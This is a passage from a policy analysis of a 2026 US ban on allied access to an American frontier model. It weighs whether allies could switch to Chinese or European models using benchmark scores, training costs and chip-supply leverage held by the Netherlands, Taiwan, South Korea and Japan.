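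Allies also had some leverage over nuclear materials. In the 1940s the United States depended largely on uranium from Canada and the Belgian Congo. By the mid-1950s it had found enough at home for its military needs, and that leverage faded. Dutch, Japanese and Taiwanese leverage over chips may last longer, since building chip factories is probably harder than opening mines.

AI models also become obsolete much faster than nuclear weapons. Britain tested its first atomic bomb five years and nine months after secretly deciding to build one, and the bomb was still useful. An ally that started in June 2026 and took as long would finish in March 2032, by which time a copy of Fable 5 would be obsolete. But the ally could start with an open-weight model that someone else had already trained, whereas Britain had to build its own bomb factories in 1947.

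## Whether allies could replace American models

CEPA argues that by restricting access to frontier models, Washington "encourages both US rivals and allies to pursue AI alternatives". Allies built their own alternatives to American uranium enrichment, Urenco and Eurodif, but both already existed when the United States stopped taking new orders. For AI too, the claim depends on whether good enough alternatives exist and whether American restrictions are the reason allies turn to them.

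### The best models outside the United States

Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, combines nine tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge into one score, the Intelligence Index. The current version dates from 27 October. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranks first (Artificial Analysis, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*) and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra ranks second (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). The score for Mistral, the French company, comes from Artificial Analysis' *Mistral*. Kimi K3.1 Pro's score dates from October, before Moonshot published the model's weights.

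| Model | Developer's country | Can anyone download the weights? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Fable 5.2** | United States | No | 65 |
| **GPT-6.2 Astra** | United States | No | 62 |
| **Kimi K3.1 Pro** | China | Yes, since 4 November | 46 |
| **DeepSeek V4.1 Flash** | China | Yes | 32 |
| **GLM-5.3** | China | Yes | 32 |
| **Mistral Large 4** | France | Yes | 26 |

Downing (2026) reports in *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* that Large 4 was the best model from outside the United States and China when Mistral launched it in October, so it ranked above any Japanese, South Korean or Canadian model in those tests. It still scores below Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, which gets 36. It is also worse value than OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, which scored 55 and cost $1.27 for an average task in the tests, compared with $2.06 for Large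 4.

The gap depends heavily on the tests. On the previous version of the Artificial Analysis index, the best open-weight model was 3 points behind the leader. When the current version came out, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 12 points behind, and the best models whose weights were already public were 26 behind. The score of the Large 4 preview fell from 38 to 25. Artificial Analysis had replaced easier tests and now bases 60 per cent of the index on questions or answers that developers cannot see. Developers can tune a model to public questions, so the new version is probably a better guide to how models handle unfamiliar, difficult work. A company that only needs letters summarised would notice much less difference between them.

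Mistral calls Large 4 the best open-weight model for coding, citing a score of 19.7 per cent on FrontierCode 2.0, against 19.3 per cent for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The benchmark tests whether a project's maintainer would accept the model's code. When Artificial Analysis ran the test, a version of the DeepSeek model scored 28 per cent and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 46 per cent. Mistral also reports that, in blind comparisons, human graders preferred Opus 5.5's code to Large 4's for 78 per cent of prompts.

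Large 4 does relatively better in cybersecurity, the capability that prompted the June ban. Mistral reports that it scored 51 per cent on a test of finding, reproducing and patching software flaws, close to DeepSeek's 57 and Xiaomi's 56. An ally that chose the European model over these Chinese ones for defensive work would lose little performance.

The substitutes can fail completely on expert work. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* includes a test of tax work in which a model passes only if it meets 95 per cent of the marking criteria. The American models Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra passed 9.6 per cent and 4.8 per cent of attempts. Among the substitutes, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash passed 1.2 per cent and Large 4 passed none. A tax adviser would have to check the work of any of these models.

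### What customers could use during the ban

The ban gave customers little immediate reason to leave American companies. On 16 June, four days after it began, Artificial Analysis (2026) listed Fable 5 at 60 on an earlier version of the index but marked it unavailable. Claude Opus 4.8, which the ban did not cover, scored 56, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 55. The next day, Artificial Analysis' *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model* (2026) gave GLM-5.2, a new Chinese model, a score of 51. A French customer who switched from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 would have moved to a model that scored four points lower, while one who switched to GLM-5.2 would have dropped nine points and had to change supplier.

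A month later, the choice between American and Chinese models was closer. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July, and Artificial Analysis (2026) scored it at 57, one point above Opus 4.8. But OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 59, so a customer who lost access to Fable 5 again could still have switched to an American model that scored slightly higher than Kimi K3.

A ban on every American frontier model would have a much larger effect. On December's figures, a foreign customer would fall from 65 to 46 by switching to Kimi K3.1 Pro, or to 26 if its government or its own rules excluded Chinese models. An ally's need for American access therefore depends partly on its willingness to use Chinese models.

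### Whether customers moved

Benchmark scores show which models customers could have chosen, but they do not measure adoption. Nolan (2026) reports in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* that Mistral is pitching Large 4 to businesses worried about losing access to closed AI. The pitch suggests that Mistral's salespeople hear this worry from customers, but it does not show that many have switched.

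Cloud companies and the aggregators that sell many developers' models have better evidence, and could publish each model's weekly use by customer country from May 2026 onwards. Download counts would be much less informative, because one downloaded copy can serve a whole company or go unused.

The figures would also need a comparison group, since GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 came out within five weeks of the ban and would have attracted users anyway. American companies could serve as that group because they lost Fable 5 for the same 18 days but had less reason to expect a future order aimed at them. If Chinese models' share of use rose by 5 percentage points among German companies and by 4 among American ones, better Chinese models could explain most of the German rise, and fear of another cut-off could explain about 1 point.

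Contract renewals would show slower changes, such as a bank adding a second supplier to its contract while it keeps using Claude. Usage figures would not show that change until the next ban.

### Chinese models as a replacement

GMF cites reports that the best Chinese models can do most of what Fable 5 does, so allies have an alternative that American export controls cannot block. The weights are free to download, and a ministry that runs the models on its own computers sends no prompts abroad. However, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro needs eleven chips, while Large 4 needs only four of the same type.

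The Chicago Policy Review warns that Europe would be exchanging its dependence on the United States for a deeper dependence on China, and compares this to Europe's experience with Chinese electric vehicles. The objection is strong for models hosted in China but weaker for downloaded weights, which no government can switch off. Users would still depend on Chinese companies to keep publishing new models, and would have to check the weights for hidden weaknesses.

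American sanctions are another risk. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that on 22 July the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said Moonshot had built Kimi K3 by distilling Claude Fable 5, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions. Fable 5 had been on public sale for less than three weeks in total when Kimi K3 came out, which left Moonshot little time to collect the model's answers and train on them. Sanctions could make a German bank wary of buying services from Moonshot whether or not the accusation was right.

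If Chinese developers rely heavily on American models' answers to train their own, Chinese models give allies only a partial substitute, because stronger safeguards against distillation would slow those models' improvement.

### The cost of catching up

According to *Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026), Mistral trained Large 4 from scratch on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips in its own European data centres. That is a modest number; in 2025 the US government authorised the Emirati company G42 to buy about nine times as many similar chips.

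A project of Mistral's size also needs a manageable amount of electricity. An Nvidia rack of 72 such chips draws roughly 120 kilowatts, so 3,800 chips need a little over 6 megawatts before cooling. A cluster a hundred times larger would need more than 600 megawatts, over half the output of a large nuclear reactor, and a European developer would have to find a site where the grid could supply that much.

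The United States Studies Centre cites a forecast that a frontier model will cost more than $1 billion to train by 2027. Germany, Japan or Canada could afford that once. American AI companies attracted nearly $286 billion of private investment in 2025, according to the Chicago Policy Review, and $1 billion is less than half of one per cent of that.

Paying for successive models is harder than paying for one. A developer also needs staff, money for failed experiments and enough chips to serve its customers. The Chicago Policy Review says Europe lacks what repeated investment on this scale requires: an integrated capital market, plentiful cheap energy, cloud companies as large as the American ones, and a single public purchasing system. It argues that even rich governments struggle to bring together the money, electricity and skilled people for one generation of models and then finance another.

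A European model would not be fully independent of the United States either. Mistral can keep using Large 4 whatever the US government decides, but it would need new chips to train a much stronger successor, and American companies design the best ones, which are subject to US export rules.

### What allies have announced and spent

Most of what allies have done towards independence started before the June ban or is still a plan.

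| Step | Timing | Status |
|---|---|---|
| **EU technology sovereignty package** | Announced shortly before the ban | A plan to rely less on American cloud services, chips and models |
| **National AI programmes in France, Japan, South Korea, India, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates** | Under way before the ban | Billions of dollars invested |
| **French domestic intelligence agency leaving Palantir** | Announced in June | Decision to use a French supplier |
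| **German domestic intelligence agency changing supplier** | Date unclear | Change made |
| **Mistral Large 4** | Launched 6 October, weights published 29 October | Finished product |

The EU wrote its sovereignty package before the order, so the package was not a response to it. The extra technology money in the EU's next long-term budget will not be available until 2028. The French intelligence agency probably also began leaving Palantir before the ban, since intelligence agencies rarely change suppliers within days.

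Large 4 is the clearest case of money spent before the ban. Mistral launched it 116 days after the ban, which is too little time to plan and build a data centre and then train a trillion-parameter model. The ban may have helped Mistral sell the model, but it isn't why Mistral built it.

This timing weakens the claim that the ban itself pushed allies to build alternatives. American policy may still have contributed, because the Diffusion Rule and other disputes had already made European governments uneasy. A better test would be whether budgets passed after June 2026 include more money for computing power and model training than the same governments had planned in May, and how much of that money they spend.

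### Australia's case for bargaining

Australia's defence minister, Richard Marles, responded to the ban by saying the country should "build some agency" in AI. The United States Studies Centre argues that this should not mean building a frontier model. It notes that none of the six countries with national programmes has produced a model comparable to the leading American or Chinese ones. Australia would start later and with fewer advantages.

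The centre would rather spend the money on critical minerals, data centres and specialised data for training AI. It also wants Australia's new AI Safety Institute and its counterparts abroad to test models for jailbreaks, so that officials could restrict particular models on evidence they could check. It argues that a slightly worse model matters for national security work, because Australia's defenders would be looking for malware with weaker tools than their opponents have.

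The main objection is that a country with no alternative has to accept whatever terms it gets. The centre itself accepts that national investment brings choice, backup and skills, but an ally can have a backup without a frontier model. A hospital that lost Claude could keep processing its letters with Large 4, although its security team would miss flaws that Claude would have found. Australia could run an existing open-weight model on local computers for a small fraction of the cost of training its own, and keep bargaining for access to the best models.

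### What allies could withhold

American developers depend on allied companies for the chips that train and run their models, which gives some allies a means of retaliating:

| Ally | What its companies supply | What weakens the threat |
|---|---|---|
| **Netherlands** | ASML's lithography machines, which print the finest chip patterns and have no commercial rival | Machines already in factories keep working, and some parts come from the United States |
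| **Taiwan** | Most of the world's advanced AI chips | Taiwan relies on American military support |
| **South Korea** | Most of the high-speed memory in AI chips | The American company Micron also makes it |
| **Japan** | Specialised chemicals for making chips | A cut-off would first hit factories in Taiwan and South Korea |

Export bans by allies would take effect slowly. Washington cut off Fable 5 within hours, but if the Netherlands stopped selling lithography machines, American companies could keep using the chips they already had, and existing factories would go on making more. The ally's exporters would lose sales immediately. A chip shortage would also leave American providers with less computing power for foreign customers, including those in the country that imposed the ban.

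The Gulf states can offer money and energy instead. They could slow American expansion by withdrawing either, though the Chicago Policy Review notes that none of these strengths gives a country everything it needs for frontier AI.

Allies could stop helping the United States restrict China, which would be cheaper than replacing American models. GMF argues that no credible control regime for frontier AI will work without Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea. If the Dutch government relaxed its limits on ASML's sales to China, the company would gain customers instead of losing them. Washington would then have to impose its own limits on Dutch machines, as the bill that angered the Dutch and Japanese governments would.

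The threat is most credible from the Netherlands and Japan, because China still wants their chipmaking equipment. Poland, Portugal and Australia have no comparable export to withhold. If access to models depended on this kind of leverage, these three countries would need to bargain through the EU or alongside allies that have it.
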